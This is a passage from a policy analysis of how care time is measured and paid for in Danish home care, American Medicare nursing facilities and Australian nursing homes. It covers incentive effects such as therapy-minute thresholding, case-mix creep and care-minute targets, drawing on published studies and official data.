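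Care workers may not get the discretion that the rules allow. In the seven municipalities, Kjellberg and colleagues found two successful trials of packages or wider discretion for staff, and three that ended after working poorly. They warn that the planner may take over the assessor's job of adding services to a list. In their view, discretion works when teams make the decisions, plan whole visits and follow the budget closely, so that they offset extra time for one client with less time for another who needs less that week.

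Minutes remain in the price. Viborg Kommune's *Forløbs- og afregningskatalog 2025* (2025) sets out how one municipality pays. An assessor scores a new client's limitations in personal care from 0 (none) to 4 (total), and the score decides the package. Each package has an average number of weekly minutes for each kind of help, and the price is

weekly price = sum of (minutes × hourly rate ÷ 60).

For a client with moderate limitations who needs long-term care, the package contains 34 minutes of practical help, 265 of personal care, 2 of retraining and 3 at night. At the 2025 rates for private providers, the long-term packages work out as follows:

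| Limitations in personal care | Minutes behind the price | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|
| Slight (1) | 120 | 1,188 kroner |
| Moderate (2) | 304 | 3,265 kroner |
| Severe or total (3–4) | 710 | 8,053 kroner |

In Denmark, a provider with a moderately limited client receives 3,265 kroner whether its staff spend 304 or 250 minutes with her that week. It doesn't have to tell the assessor about a few bad days, and it asks for a new package only when her needs have changed for 14 days. Workers therefore have no reason to wait in the client's home until the half hour is up, as they do in England. But the provider also saves money by providing less care, which was at least visible under the English system.

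The client's score is worth watching because the provider updates it once she is in the system, although the municipality must approve a change of package. If she recovers enough to move from moderate to slight, the provider loses 2,076 kroner a week. It also has less work to do, but if it reports the recovery late, it keeps the higher price for the lighter work. There is no evidence yet that any provider has done so.

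### Holding providers to account

Danish municipalities can pay providers by the package, by the hour or by a mixture of the two, using a price calculator from KL, the municipalities' association. KL and BDO's *Vejledning til beregning af forløbstakster for helhedspleje under godkendelsesmodellen* (2025), a guide to calculating the prices, explains that where a municipality approves providers without price competition, it must pay them its own average long-run cost for the same care. The municipality recalculates the price at least once a year. If its actual costs were higher than the price, it pays providers the difference, and if they were lower, providers pay it back. A unit in the competition authority can check the prices.

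These rules control the price of a package much more closely than its contents. Other checks cover the care itself. Municipalities set quality requirements for providers, a separate act governs supervision of elderly care, and clients can change provider, in Viborg with four weeks' notice. The main act's values, which include self-determination and trust in staff, set a direction but create no rights or duties by themselves, according to official guidance published by Retsinformation, the state's legal database.

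The Danish Health Authority announced a national evaluation in May 2026 (Sundhedsstyrelsen, *Orientering om evaluering af ældrereformen*, 2026) but has not yet published results. A 2024–25 survey of home help clients will give the evaluators a rough baseline. About 77% of the 53,000 clients who answered were satisfied, but another 70,000 did not reply, according to a government note, *Tilfredshed med hjemmehjælp i landets kommuner* (2025). *Autonomi slår økonomi i brugertilfredshed i hjemmeplejen* (2025), from the free-market think tank CEPOS, reports that satisfaction ranged from 59% to 95% between municipalities and ranks autonomy above money as an explanation.

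Home help was already shrinking before the act. VIVE's *Ældre, der modtager hjemmehjælp, får færre timer om ugen* (2026) shows that clients aged 80 and over were allotted 3.7 hours a week in 2014 and 2.9 in the first half of 2025, while the share of that age group getting any help fell from 34% to 25%. Better health, more rehabilitation or tighter budgets could each explain part of this, and VIVE draws no conclusion about quality. If hours keep falling under the new act, clients may find it harder to prove that they have lost something, because a broad package lets the provider change what they get, whereas under the old system the municipality granted them particular services.

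## Therapy minutes in American nursing facilities

Denmark's new packages pay a provider the same sum however many minutes its staff spend with a client. Medicare, the American health programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, made a comparable change in October 2019, when it stopped paying nursing facilities by the therapy minute. All facilities switched on the same day and reported therapy minutes to the government before and after. The evidence is therefore much better than in home care, though researchers still disagree on whether patients were worse off.

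### Five groups of patients

Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility after at least three days in hospital, for example for a broken hip or a stroke. The stay includes nursing and up to three kinds of therapy. Physical therapy helps with movement, occupational therapy with tasks such as dressing, and speech therapy with speech and swallowing. For years Medicare repaid facilities' costs. Its bill for these stays rose from $1.7 billion in 1990 to $10.2 billion in 1998, when it moved to fixed daily rates, according to Prusynski's doctoral dissertation, *Rehabilitation Processes in Skilled Nursing Facilities in the Context of Shifting Policy* (2022).

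The daily rate depended on the patient's payment group. Staff added up the patient's therapy minutes over seven days, counting half the minutes of a session that two patients shared and a quarter of those in a group session. They entered the total in a standard assessment, which placed most patients in one of five therapy groups. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Medicare Payment System for Skilled Nursing Facilities Needs to Be Reevaluated* (2015) sets Medicare's average payment for therapy in each group against the facilities' average cost in fiscal year 2012:

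| Group | Therapy minutes in seven days | Payment per day | Cost per day | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45–149 | $37 | $26 | $11 |
| Medium | 150–324 | $67 | $48 | $19 |
| High | 325–499 | $104 | $74 | $30 |
| Very high | 500–719 | $156 | $111 | $45 |
| Ultra-high | 720 or more | $231 | $165 | $66 |

Payments for therapy exceeded its cost in every group, and the surplus was six times as large in the highest group as in the lowest. Facilities therefore had a reason to move patients into higher groups, but extra minutes that didn't change a patient's group added cost and no income.

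### What the 720th minute was worth

The last daily rates under this rule, for fiscal year 2019, appear in CMS's *Medicare Program; Prospective Payment System and Consolidated Billing for Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2018). These are the rates for a patient in an urban facility who needed a middling amount of help with everyday tasks:

| Therapy minutes in seven days | Daily rate | Seven days |
|---|---|---|
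| 325–499 | $424.68 | $2,973 |
| 500–719 | $468.94 | $3,283 |
| 720 or more | $631.22 | $4,419 |

The 500th minute of the week was worth $310 to the facility. The 720th was worth $1,136, and the 721st was worth nothing.

By the inspector general's figures, ultra-high therapy cost at most $1.60 a minute in 2012 ($165 × 7 ÷ 720). A facility with a patient at 710 minutes could therefore spend about $16 on ten more minutes and receive $1,136 more. Taking a patient from 500 minutes to 720 would have cost about $350. Costs had probably risen by 2019, but they would have had to more than triple to cancel the gain. About half of the $1,136 came from a higher nursing rate in the top group, although ten more minutes of therapy would hardly increase the nursing a patient needed.

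Patients who needed a lot of therapy faced the opposite problem. If a patient would have benefited from 800 minutes, the facility had to pay for the last 80 itself.

### The spike in the records

Facilities responded much as expected given these rates. According to CMS's *Observations on Therapy Utilization Trends*, the share of assessments showing 720 to 739 minutes rose from 5% in fiscal year 2005 to 33% in 2013. Assessments also clustered just above 500 minutes. The ultra-high group accounted for 44.8% of paid days in 2011 and more than half in 2013.

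This is thresholding, as in the English half-hour visits that ended at 23 minutes, but on a national scale. CMS's *Medicare Skilled Nursing Facility (SNF) Transparency Data (CY2013)* (2016) reports that 65% of assessments in the ultra-high group fell between 720 and 730 minutes, and 51% of those in the very high group fell between 500 and 510. The 65% is consistent with the earlier 33%, which counts all assessments, because the ultra-high group made up roughly half of them. At 215 facilities, every ultra-high assessment fell within ten minutes of the threshold. CMS authorised its auditors to investigate.

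The inspector general found that patients' key characteristics stayed largely the same from 2011 to 2013, so a change in patients does not explain the shift. The office calculated that the increase in billing cost Medicare $1.1 billion in 2012 and 2013. Its earlier review had found errors in a quarter of the claims for 2009, mostly because facilities billed for more therapy than they gave or than was reasonable. One woman, who was in hospice care before and after her stay, received physical therapy five days a week for five weeks, although she had asked for it to stop, according to her medical records.

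Her case is extreme, and the spike cannot show how common such cases were. Facilities gave some of the patients at 720 minutes extra therapy to reach the threshold, and stopped treating others there too soon. The pattern also suggests that many therapists had little freedom to decide how long a patient should exercise, though none of these reports includes therapists' own accounts.

### Did thresholding hurt patients?

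Prusynski, Frogner and colleagues (2023), in *Is More Always Better?*, studied 934,677 Medicare patients who entered 13,949 facilities in 2018. They counted a patient as thresholded if any assessment during the stay showed therapy time no more than ten minutes above the minimum for the patient's group, and 56.4% met this definition. They compared these patients with the rest, adjusting for average therapy per day, age, illness, mental state and type of facility.

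Thresholded patients did slightly better than other patients. Their odds of improving in walking or moving about were 1.07 times as high, so if 50% of otherwise similar patients improved, 51.7% of thresholded patients would. Their odds of going home or to another community setting were 1.03 times as high, which would raise a share of 66.7% to 67.3%. Differences this small are statistically clear only because the study is so large. The only larger difference was in discharge home among patients with less than 500 minutes of therapy a week, where the odds ratio was 1.27. That would raise the same 66.7% to 72%.

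Prusynski and her colleagues suggest that the extra minutes may have helped, especially for patients who had few to begin with. This is plausible, but their main comparison already holds average daily therapy constant, so extra minutes cannot easily explain its result. The comparison among low-volume patients groups everyone below 500 minutes, so a thresholded patient with 330 minutes may do better than one with 200 because she had much more therapy, whether or not she was near a threshold. Patients also have to be well enough to finish the last session needed to reach a threshold.

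By contrast, earlier studies of whole facilities, which Prusynski reviews in her dissertation, found worse outcomes at facilities that thresholded more. More of their patients returned to hospital within 30 days, and one study found that fewer went home, though these effects were also very small. Both sets of findings can be true, because a facility that manages therapy around payment may also spend less on nurses, which would worsen its overall results even if the extra therapy helps each patient a little.

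These studies give little sign that thresholding harmed the typical patient. The stronger objection is to the price, since Medicare could pay more than $1,000 for ten minutes of therapy that made little difference.

### Payment by patient characteristics

On 1 October 2019 Medicare replaced the therapy groups with the Patient-Driven Payment Model. The new daily rate is the sum of separate amounts for physical therapy, occupational therapy, speech therapy, nursing, and drugs and supplies, plus a flat amount for overheads. Each of the first five depends on the patient's recorded condition, such as the main diagnosis and the ability to move and eat unaided. A facility now receives the same amount for a patient's physical therapy whether it provides 30 minutes or 300. In the multitask model's terms, the rate on recorded minutes fell to zero, though facilities still had to pay for the therapy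 they provided.

Facilities cut therapists' hours almost immediately. Skilled Nursing News' *Therapy Staffing Dropped Up to 10% at Nursing Homes* (2021) reports a study in *Health Affairs* that compared the last quarter of 2019 with the same quarter in the previous two years. Staffing was 6% lower for physical and occupational therapists and 10% lower for their assistants. Most of the cuts were among contractors. Prusynski, Leland and colleagues (2021), in *Therapy Staffing in Skilled Nursing Facilities Declined*, likewise found the largest immediate declines among assistants and contract staff.

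Prusynski's dissertation, based on staffing data from 12,892 facilities, found larger cuts at for-profit facilities and those that had provided the most intensive therapy, which suggests that payment had driven some of that therapy. But facilities with more racially diverse patients also lost more qualified therapists, and the data contain no evidence that their patients needed therapists less.

Facilities also moved patients into shared sessions. Under the old rule, only a half or a quarter of those minutes had counted, and fewer than 1% of therapy plans included them. Soon after the change, about 30% did. Sharing saves staff time, but patients may not lose by it, since they can learn from watching one another and may enjoy the company. Prusynski reported that in 2018, patients who had up to a quarter of their therapy in shared sessions did better than those who had none, while those who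 had more than a quarter did no better. These patients may have differed in other ways. Still, the old rule seems to have discouraged a useful form of therapy.

### Hip fracture patients before and after the change

Rahman, White and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization*, used the switch as a natural experiment. They studied 201,084 patients with hip fractures, who almost always need therapy, so facilities had less scope to change the kind of patient they admitted. Patients who arrived in late September and early October 2019 should have been much alike, apart from the rule that applied to them. The method, called regression discontinuity, fits a smooth curve through the results by date of admission and estimates how far it jumps on the day of the change:

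Y = τD + f(t) + γz + ε

Here f(t) is the curve over time, and D changes from 0 to 1 on 1 October 2019, so τ is the jump on that date. The other symbols are the same as in the Swedish model, and the controls include age, sex, facility and time of year.

| Outcome | Estimated jump | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy per day in the first week | −12.3 minutes | −13.3 to −11.3 |
| Return to hospital within 40 days | +0.3 points | −1.5 to +2.1 |
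| Stay of more than 40 days | −2.7 points | −4.8 to −0.5 |
| Dependence at discharge (scale of 0 to 28) | 0.04 | −0.2 to +0.3 |

Therapy fell by about 13% from an average of 97 minutes a day, and patients were no more likely to return to hospital and no more dependent when they left. Long stays also fell, but that result is less reliable because some patients had no discharge assessment yet when the study ended.

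The spikes in weekly therapy minutes also disappeared. Before the change, more than 55% of these patients received just enough therapy for the ultra-high group, which required 720 minutes a week. Afterwards the weekly totals formed a bell shape with a peak between 451 and 500 minutes. Therapists would probably not have changed their practice so quickly if the 720 minutes had reflected clinical judgement. The new peak may not be the right amount either, because facilities now save money by providing less therapy.

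The finding of no change also has limits. The range for returns to hospital includes an increase of two percentage points, or about one extra return for every ten before. The therapy minutes cover only the first week, so the study provides little evidence about therapy later in the stay. The dependence score covers tasks such as walking and moving between bed and chair, so it would probably miss a patient who can walk to the bathroom but has become too afraid to go to the shops.

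### A less reassuring analysis

Prusynski, Humbert and colleagues (2026), in *The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes*, covered 3.5 million stays between January 2018 and September 2021. Average therapy fell from 122.2 minutes per day of therapy to 96.5 after the payment change and 87.7 during the pandemic. The researchers used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a change into the part that works through one particular channel, here therapy minutes, and everything else:

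total effect = direct effect + (a × b),

where a is the change in minutes that followed the reform, and b is the change in the outcome that goes with one more minute. These are their estimates for the payment change, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Total | Through fewer minutes | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge home without death or readmission in the next 30 days | +1.0 | −4.3 | +5.3 |
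| Hospital readmission within 30 days of leaving | −0.2 | +2.7 | −2.9 |

The total effect is slightly beneficial, which fits the hip fracture study. The researchers are concerned about the middle column. They think the reform would have done considerably more good if facilities had kept up therapy, and that policymakers should treat therapy as a way to get more patients home.

That conclusion depends on b. Minutes fell by about 26 a day, so a loss of 4.3 points works out to roughly 1.7 points for every ten minutes. The estimate comes partly from comparing patients who had more therapy with those who had less, and frail or confused patients can often manage less. The researchers adjusted for many signs of frailty, including dementia, other illnesses and dependence at admission, but records rarely show how tired or discouraged someone is.

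The last column also implies that something other than therapy raised successful discharges by 5.3 points within five months of the reform, which is hard to explain. Because the total change is fixed, overstating the effect of therapy overstates the effect of everything else by the same amount. If frailty accounts for three quarters of the link between minutes and discharge, the lost therapy lowered successful discharges by 1.1 points and everything else raised them by 2.1, which is easier to believe.

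Facilities also began reporting minutes differently in October 2019. Before then, the researchers had to add up the minutes from the periods that each assessment covered. Afterwards, they used a total for the whole stay. Because facilities had an incentive to fit therapy into the periods that determined payment, the earlier figures may be somewhat too high and the calculated fall too large.

### Waste, or care that nobody measured?

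Some of the lost minutes were surely waste. The woman in hospice care did not want her therapy, and hip fracture patients lost more than an hour of therapy a week with no visible effect on their recorded outcomes. The speed of the cuts, and their size at the facilities that had provided the most therapy, also suggest waste.

But facilities also cut minutes that did some good. The new rule gives them no reason to treat a patient at 720 minutes differently from one at 200, although the second probably has more to lose from a cut. The early results also cover only a modest cut over a few months. Therapy fell further during the pandemic, and successful discharges fell too, but the virus disrupted nursing facilities so much that its effects are hard to separate from those of lost therapy.

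None of these studies measured the relationship between patient and therapist. A therapist who works with a patient for an hour and a half a day may know her better than any other member of staff does, and may notice that she is afraid of falling or has stopped eating. Medicare's old rule paid for that time, though not for this purpose. The new rule doesn't pay for the time or the relationship, and the usual outcome data would not show the loss.

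Thresholding also made it harder to find out how much therapy patients need. Prusynski notes that so many patients received 720 minutes that researchers had few comparable patients who received 600 or 850. Medicare paid for therapy by the minute for two decades but learned surprisingly little about how much each minute helped patients. A required minimum, like the one Australia sets for care minutes in nursing homes, could be a safeguard, but someone would have to choose the number with little evidence to guide them.

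### From minutes to diagnoses

The reform was supposed to leave total payments to facilities unchanged, but Prusynski's dissertation reports that payments rose by about $1.7 billion, or 5%, in 2020, while facilities were providing less therapy. CMS later cut the rates by 4.6% over two years to correct the increase.

Rahman and colleagues found no abrupt change in hip fracture patients' age or dependence at admission when the new rule took effect. But the share with recorded shortness of breath rose from 11.2% to 17.7%, and the share with a recorded stroke rose from 4.1% to 7.1%. The researchers left these diagnoses out of their adjustments because facilities might be over-reporting them.

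In April 2026 CMS published figures for all patients and asked for comments on what to do about "case-mix creep", meaning a rise in recorded illness that does not reflect sicker patients. Facilities recorded malnutrition in 5% of stays before the reform and in 47% in fiscal year 2024. Recorded swallowing disorders rose from 4% to 21%, and recorded depression from 4% to 19%. Meanwhile the median daily cost of physical therapy fell from $67 to $51, and that of speech therapy from $34 to $28.

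Facilities can reasonably explain part of this. The old rule gave them little reason to record malnutrition, so the 5% was probably too low. Old people who have just left hospital are often underweight, and a facility that looks for malnutrition will find more of it. Median speech therapy costs fell while recorded swallowing disorders rose fivefold, but the median describes a typical patient, who still has no such disorder. It could fall even if facilities spent more on the fifth who do.

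CMS tried to separate real changes from changes in coding. It used hospital claims from before the nursing stay, which the facility does not write, and the trend in the years before the reform to predict how ill patients should have looked on average between 2020 and 2024. It then divided this target by the average that facilities reported:

| Part of the daily rate | Reported index | Target index | Implied change in payment |
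|---|---|---|---|
| Physical therapy | 1.440 | 1.487 | +3.3% |
| Occupational therapy | 1.439 | 1.498 | +4.1% |
| Speech therapy | 1.714 | 1.441 | −15.9% |
| Drugs and supplies | 1.227 | 1.204 | −1.9% |
| Nursing | 1.661 | 1.485 | −10.6% |

A single correction would cut these rates by 4.3% at every facility, whatever its coding habits. Suppose two urban facilities have equally ill patients, and one accurately records a nursing index of 1.485 while the other records 1.661. At the 2027 base rate of $135.02, the accurate facility receives $200.50 a day for nursing and the other receives $224.27. A 10.6% cut would lower the second facility's payment to about $200.50, the correct amount, but it would also lower the accurate facility's payment to about $179. After a few such corrections, the accurate facility would have good reason to start recording more.

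HFMA's *Medicare Program; Prospective Payment System and Consolidated Billing for Skilled Nursing Facilities* summarises the comments. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, supported a correction and wanted a separate one for each part of the rate. Opponents, including some providers, attributed the figures to better record keeping and sicker patients, and objected to the use of data from the pandemic. The final rule in July made no correction, and CMS (2026) said only that it would consider the comments in future rules. The HHS Office of Inspector General had recommended an adjustment for case-mix creep in 2015, when the creep was in therapy minutes, and its website lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

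Inflated diagnoses may be worse for patients than inflated therapy minutes. A facility that wanted the ultra-high rate had to send a therapist back for another ten minutes, unless it falsified the record. Now it can raise its rate by adding a diagnosis, which benefits the patient only if somebody then treats the condition.

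## Care minute targets in Australian nursing homes

Like Medicare since 2019, Australia pays nursing homes according to residents' needs, but since October 2023 it has also required each home to meet a target for "care minutes", the staff time provided per resident per day. Since April 2026, most city homes that miss their target have received less money.

### Why a public inquiry asked for minutes

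The Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, a public inquiry that reported in March 2021, found that nursing homes often failed to provide basic care, such as help with washing and eating. According to *Care minutes* (2026), a guide for providers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the commissioners considered staffing levels vital to good care and recommended a minimum that would vary with residents' needs. The Australian National Audit Office cites estimates prepared for the commission that nursing homes provided 180 minutes of care per resident per day in 2018–19, including 36 from a registered nurse.

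The government accepted the recommendation and committed 3.9 billion Australian dollars over four years. From October 2022 it funded homes to provide an average of 200 minutes of care per resident per day, including 40 from a registered nurse. This average became compulsory a year later, and in October 2024 it rose to 215 minutes, including 44 from a registered nurse. For a home with 100 residents, 215 minutes each is about 358 hours of work a day, or 45 eight-hour shifts.

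### How a home gets its target

Independent assessors place each permanent resident in one of 13 classes. The class determines part of what the government pays for her, and also how many minutes she adds to the home's target, from 128 in class 2 to 268 in classes 1 and 13. The home's target is the average:

target = sum of (minutes for each class × days residents spent in it) ÷ total days.

The department gives an example for October to December 2025, which uses the residents of June to August:

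| Class | Minutes per day | Of which registered nurse | Resident days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 185 | 41 | 276 |
| 9 | 214 | 44 | 250 |
| 10 | 229 | 44 | 276 |
| 11 | 253 | 48 | 230 |
| 13 | 268 | 51 | 276 |

That adds up to 299,922 minutes over 1,308 days, so the home must average 229.3 minutes per resident, including 45.6 from a registered nurse.

Unlike American facilities, Australian homes do not classify their own residents, but they can ask for a new assessment. The guide includes a fictional nurse, Miles, who spends half his time looking for residents who might qualify for a higher class. If he gets a resident moved from class 9 to class 11, the home receives more money but must also provide 39 more minutes of care a day.

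### Whose minutes count

Only three groups of staff can provide care minutes: registered nurses, enrolled nurses (who hold a diploma and work under a registered nurse's supervision) and personal care workers, including nursing assistants. Care minutes do not include work by allied health staff, such as physiotherapists and occupational therapists, or by lifestyle staff, who organise activities and outings.

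The rule explicitly counts conversation. A personal care worker who talks with a resident or reads to her earns the home the same minutes as one who washes her. But the worker's job matters as much as the activity. The guide's invented care worker, Kate, spends 60% of her time on personal care, 30% keeping individual residents company and 10% running group activities. The group activities don't count, so the home gets credit for 90% of her time. Liza, a lifestyle officer, spends her days with residents, but none of her time counts, even when she keeps a resident company just as Kate does.

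Care minutes include helping a resident to eat but not bringing her the plate. They also include writing up a care plan, even if the resident is asleep at the time. If two workers spend 20 minutes together helping one resident, that counts as 40 minutes.

Homes report staff hours every quarter, and the calculation is

minutes delivered = 60 × hours of direct care ÷ resident days.

This figure is essentially the paid time on the payroll, minus work that doesn't count toward the target. Nobody records how many minutes of care each resident receives, so a home that averages 215 minutes may give 300 to one resident and 130 to another. The department checks the reports for implausible wages and sudden changes, and each quarter it asks a sample of homes for timesheets, pay records and agency invoices. From the 2025–26 financial year, providers must also pay an outside auditor to check an annual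 statement. Knowingly reporting false information can be a crime.

### What a missing minute costs

Before funding depended on care minutes, they already counted towards the star rating that families see when they choose a home, and the regulator could act on a shortfall. The department's *Care minutes funding changes* (2026) explains that the government took $33.41 per resident per day out of the basic payment to city homes, and now pays it back as a supplement that depends on the minutes they delivered two quarters earlier. Homes outside the cities and those that specialise in homeless residents are exempt.

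For a home that meets its registered nurse target, the supplement works like this:

| Share of total target delivered | Supplement per resident per day |
|---|---|
| Below 85% | $2.96 |
| 85% | $8.57 |
| 87.5% | $14.19 |
| 90% | $19.81 |
| 92.5% | $25.13 |
| 95% | $30.75 |
| 97.5% | $31.34 |
| 100% | $33.41 |

The last two steps pay much less than the earlier ones. Each step up to 95% brings in more than $5 per resident per day, but the last two bring in 59 cents and $2.07. On a target of 220 minutes, each step takes 5.5 more minutes, which costs about $3.57 at $38.91 an hour, the casual rate for the lowest grade of direct care worker. A home that stops at 95% therefore gives up $2.66 per resident per day and saves about $7.13 in wages. With 100 residents, it gains roughly $163,000 a year.

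The scale also penalises shortfalls in registered nurse time lightly. A home that meets its total target but provides less than 85% of its registered nurse minutes loses only $2.96, although nurses are the most expensive staff it counts. The law still requires homes to meet both targets in full, but the financial incentive stops short of that. If homes respond with thresholding, as American facilities did with therapy, they should cluster at 95% rather than 100%. The published figures group homes too coarsely to show whether they have.

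### Who meets the targets

Average staff time has risen. Homes provided about 202 minutes in the first compulsory quarter, according to the department's *Aged care reforms continue to deliver improved care*. The department's *Quarterly Financial Snapshot* (2026) reports an average of 221 minutes for January to March 2026, 41 more than the estimate for 2018–19.

Compliance has been more erratic. After the target rose in October 2024, only 37% of homes met their obligations in full, according to *The Board Pack Q3 FY25* (2025), a briefing for the industry. Egan, in *Only 38% of For Profit aged care homes comply*, reported 49% for the first quarter of 2025, and the department's *Care minutes in residential aged care in July* (2026) put it at 60% by the third. The next two quarters are the first that affect funding. The figures come from the department's *Care minutes in residential aged care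 in October* (2026) and *Care minutes in residential aged care in January* (2026):

| Homes meeting both targets | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All homes | 65% | 64% |
| City homes, all owners | 68% | 66% |
| City homes, not-for-profit | 76% | 80% |
| City homes, for-profit | 57% | 46% |
| Homes elsewhere | 60% | 59% |

Comparing city homes with the rest gives a crude test of whether the funding link worked. The department reported that 43% of city homes met both targets in July to September 2024, and noted that this was lower than elsewhere even though the industry said staff shortages were worst in the countryside. The national figure of 45% implies that about 48% of the other homes complied. By early 2026, city homes had gained 23 percentage points and the others 11, so the funding link may have added about 12 points. But city homes can recruit from a larger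 pool of workers and might have improved faster anyway.

The fall among for-profit city homes is harder to explain, since they had just become the homes with the most to lose. The later figures include 33 more of these homes, but even if all 33 had missed the targets, that alone would have lowered the share meeting them only to 54%. The average for all for-profit homes fell by only two minutes, from 220 to 218, which suggests that many homes are close to their targets. In the last quarter of 2025, 365 of the 631 homes that missed the total target missed it by five minutes or less. When so many homes are this close, counting passes and failures exaggerates small changes in care minutes.

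Fisher (2026), in *Care minute compliance falls as roster costs stay unchanged*, tracked homes across both quarters and found that 257 dropped out of compliance while 232 returned to it. This net loss of 25 homes is weak evidence for the continuing decline he describes. His firm, Mirus, sells software that shows managers where each home stands against its target.

Lack of money probably isn't the main reason for the gap between owners. In the nine months to March 2026, 78% of for-profit providers made a net profit, compared with 53% of not-for-profits. *Mandatory care minutes 'not working'* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, *The Guardian*, cites a University of Technology Sydney report that homes missing the target had the highest surplus on direct care, $25.01 per resident per day. The newspaper is hardly neutral and the article doesn't specify which months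 the figure covers, but the finding is plausible because a home with fewer staff has a smaller wage bill.

### Did more minutes bring better care?

Harrison, Harries and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Care Staffing*, analysed data from more than 2,000 homes. Flinders University's *Aged care staffing levels on the rise; but is it helping?* summarises the results. Between January 2023 and March 2024, the share of homes meeting their total care minute target rose from 41% to 53%. Government-run, city and smaller homes did better. The researchers found no association between care minutes and either residents' experiences or measures of quality.

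This result casts some doubt on the policy's assumption that more care minutes improve care, but it does not show that staff make no difference. The data end six months after the targets became compulsory and before the targets rose to 215 minutes, so they provide little evidence about large increases. Homes may also hire more staff when their residents are doing badly, which would hide a real benefit.

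Research from other settings is more favourable. *The Impact of Nursing Staffs' Working Conditions on the Quality of Care*, a review of 11 experimental or longitudinal studies, found that more nursing hours per resident were associated with fewer pressure sores and urinary infections. The Marcus Institute for Aging Research's *New Study Shows Nursing Home Staffing Patterns Can Reduce Harmful Falls* reports that American homes with more staff had fewer falls causing injury. These findings are also associations, and better-run homes may both hire more staff and prevent more falls.

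The National Audit Office called the design and early introduction of the Australian rule "largely effective", but it was judging how the rule was administered. By October 2023 the department could measure whether homes provided the required minutes but had no plan to evaluate whether those minutes improved care. The auditors recommended making such a plan, and the department agreed.

### Staff outside the count

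The department's advice to ministers had listed "care shifting" among the possible unintended consequences. For example, a home might spend less on staff whose time does not count towards the targets and use the money for staff whose time does.

The best evidence concerns allied health. Australia sets no minimum for it, and residents received an estimated 15 minutes a day, according to *Community Preferences for Allied Health Services in Residential Aged Care*. The royal commission had found this too little. *Implementation and outcomes of a novel occupational therapy service* cites research by Gibson and Isbel showing that the median time and the spending on allied health have fallen since 2022. *Exploring the Implications of Aged Care Reform on Allied Health Workforce*, an interview study, warns of too few workers and poorer outcomes for residents.

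The decline has been measured, but the warning is the opinion of people with a stake in the matter. The cause of the decline is less certain because the new funding model and the first care minute targets both began in October 2022, and the fall since then cannot be used to separate their effects. The department replies that its payments still cover allied health in full and that homes must provide it free to residents who need it. But the funding does not require a set number of allied health minutes, so a home that provides less physiotherapy can keep the money it saves unless the regulator objects.

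American research suggests that the worry is reasonable. The Center for Health Care Strategies' *Cost effective adjustments to nursing home staffing to improve quality* notes that rules aimed at one type of staff can draw resources away from other staff who also matter. *Social service staffing and quality of care outcomes in US nursing homes* found 0.6% fewer hospital admissions among long-stay residents for each extra minute of social service staffing.

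Homes can have a financial incentive to replace lifestyle staff with care workers, but nobody seems to have published evidence that they have acted on it. Suppose a city home with 100 residents has met its nurse target but delivers 217 minutes of care per resident per day against a target of 220. If it replaces a lifestyle officer who works 38 hours a week with a care worker on the same hours and wage, it adds 3.3 minutes, passes its target and earns another $2.07 per resident per day, or about $76,000 a year.

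The home could also keep Liza and change her job. If she spent just over half her time on personal care and the rest with individual residents, all of it would count toward the home's care minutes. The singing group would end, and some residents would get more one-on-one company. Whether that is a loss depends on the resident, but the home would have made the change because of what counts, before asking any of them.

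### Meals, laundry and absent workers

The department's checks on homes' reports provide evidence that care workers do kitchen and cleaning work during time counted towards the targets. Its guide lists common errors, which include counting time that staff spent serving meals, pouring tea, making beds, cleaning shower chairs and carrying laundry. The list does not show how often this happens or whether homes gave care workers these jobs because of the targets. Care workers may always have done them, and homes may have reported the whole shift.

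A home that wanted to cheat could let a kitchen assistant go, have care workers serve lunch and still report all their hours as care. The department tells homes to deduct such work, if necessary by having staff keep a logbook for a representative period. Care workers would then have to record the time they spend on tasks like pouring tea. The deduction also disadvantages homes that try to be less like hospitals. In another of the guide's examples, about 20 residents live as a household with a shared kitchen, and their care worker, Melanie, spends a fifth of her time on cooking and cleaning. That time doesn't count towards the target, although the cooking may be the best part of the day for some residents.

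The Guardian reports that homes can appear to meet the target by leaving an absent worker's name on the roster, but it gives no cases, so this claim has weaker support. The nurses' union wants more transparent rosters. The department's sample checks also cover timesheets and pay records, so a check should catch a false name that appears only on the roster.

### Repairing the measure

Enrolled nurses' time originally counted towards the total care minutes target but not the registered nurse target, so homes had reason to employ registered nurses to meet the registered nurse target and cheaper care workers to meet the rest of the total. The first fix, in October 2024, let homes meet up to 10% of the registered nurse target with enrolled nurses' time. In early 2026, enrolled nurses provided about 12 of the average 221 care minutes, and 3 of those counted towards the registered nurse target.

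In 2025 the government added staffing indicators for enrolled nurses, allied health and lifestyle staff to the quality data it collects from homes. These cover some of the work that the target leaves out. If a home replaces its lifestyle officer with a care worker, its care minutes rise but its lifestyle figure falls, and an inspector or a family comparing homes could ask why. The figures could also help researchers find out whether the targets displace other staff.

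But these indicators carry no target and do not affect the supplement. The department says that publishing enrolled nurses' minutes does not mean homes have a target for them. A home loses money if it cuts care workers, but cutting physiotherapy may only make it look worse on a website. If allied health and lifestyle time counted towards the existing target, homes could meet it by running more lifestyle sessions, such as bingo, and employing fewer people to help residents to the toilet. Separate minimums for each group would prevent this but leave managers less room to fit the staff to the residents.

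### The case for a floor

A minimum staffing level can be useful even if it doesn't measure quality. A resident who needs help to reach the toilet cannot get it from a worker who isn't there, however kind or well trained the staff are. The royal commission was worried about this kind of basic care, and Harrison and her colleagues describe the targets as the minimum that homes should provide. Their finding fits the view that enough staff are necessary for good care but do not guarantee it.

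A minimum target also creates less pressure to distort care than payment per minute does. Once a home reaches its target, another minute earns nothing, so the home has no financial reason to keep residents in therapy or have staff sit silently in their rooms. Homes just below the target still have reason to relabel work and swap staff, so the checks matter most there.

Providers have argued that the targets are impossible to meet. In 2025, when 37% of homes complied, *The Board Pack* said the department's own data confirmed this. Compliance rose to 65% within a year of that low point, so the objection now applies mainly where workers are scarce. About half the homes in regional centres and large rural towns still miss at least one target.

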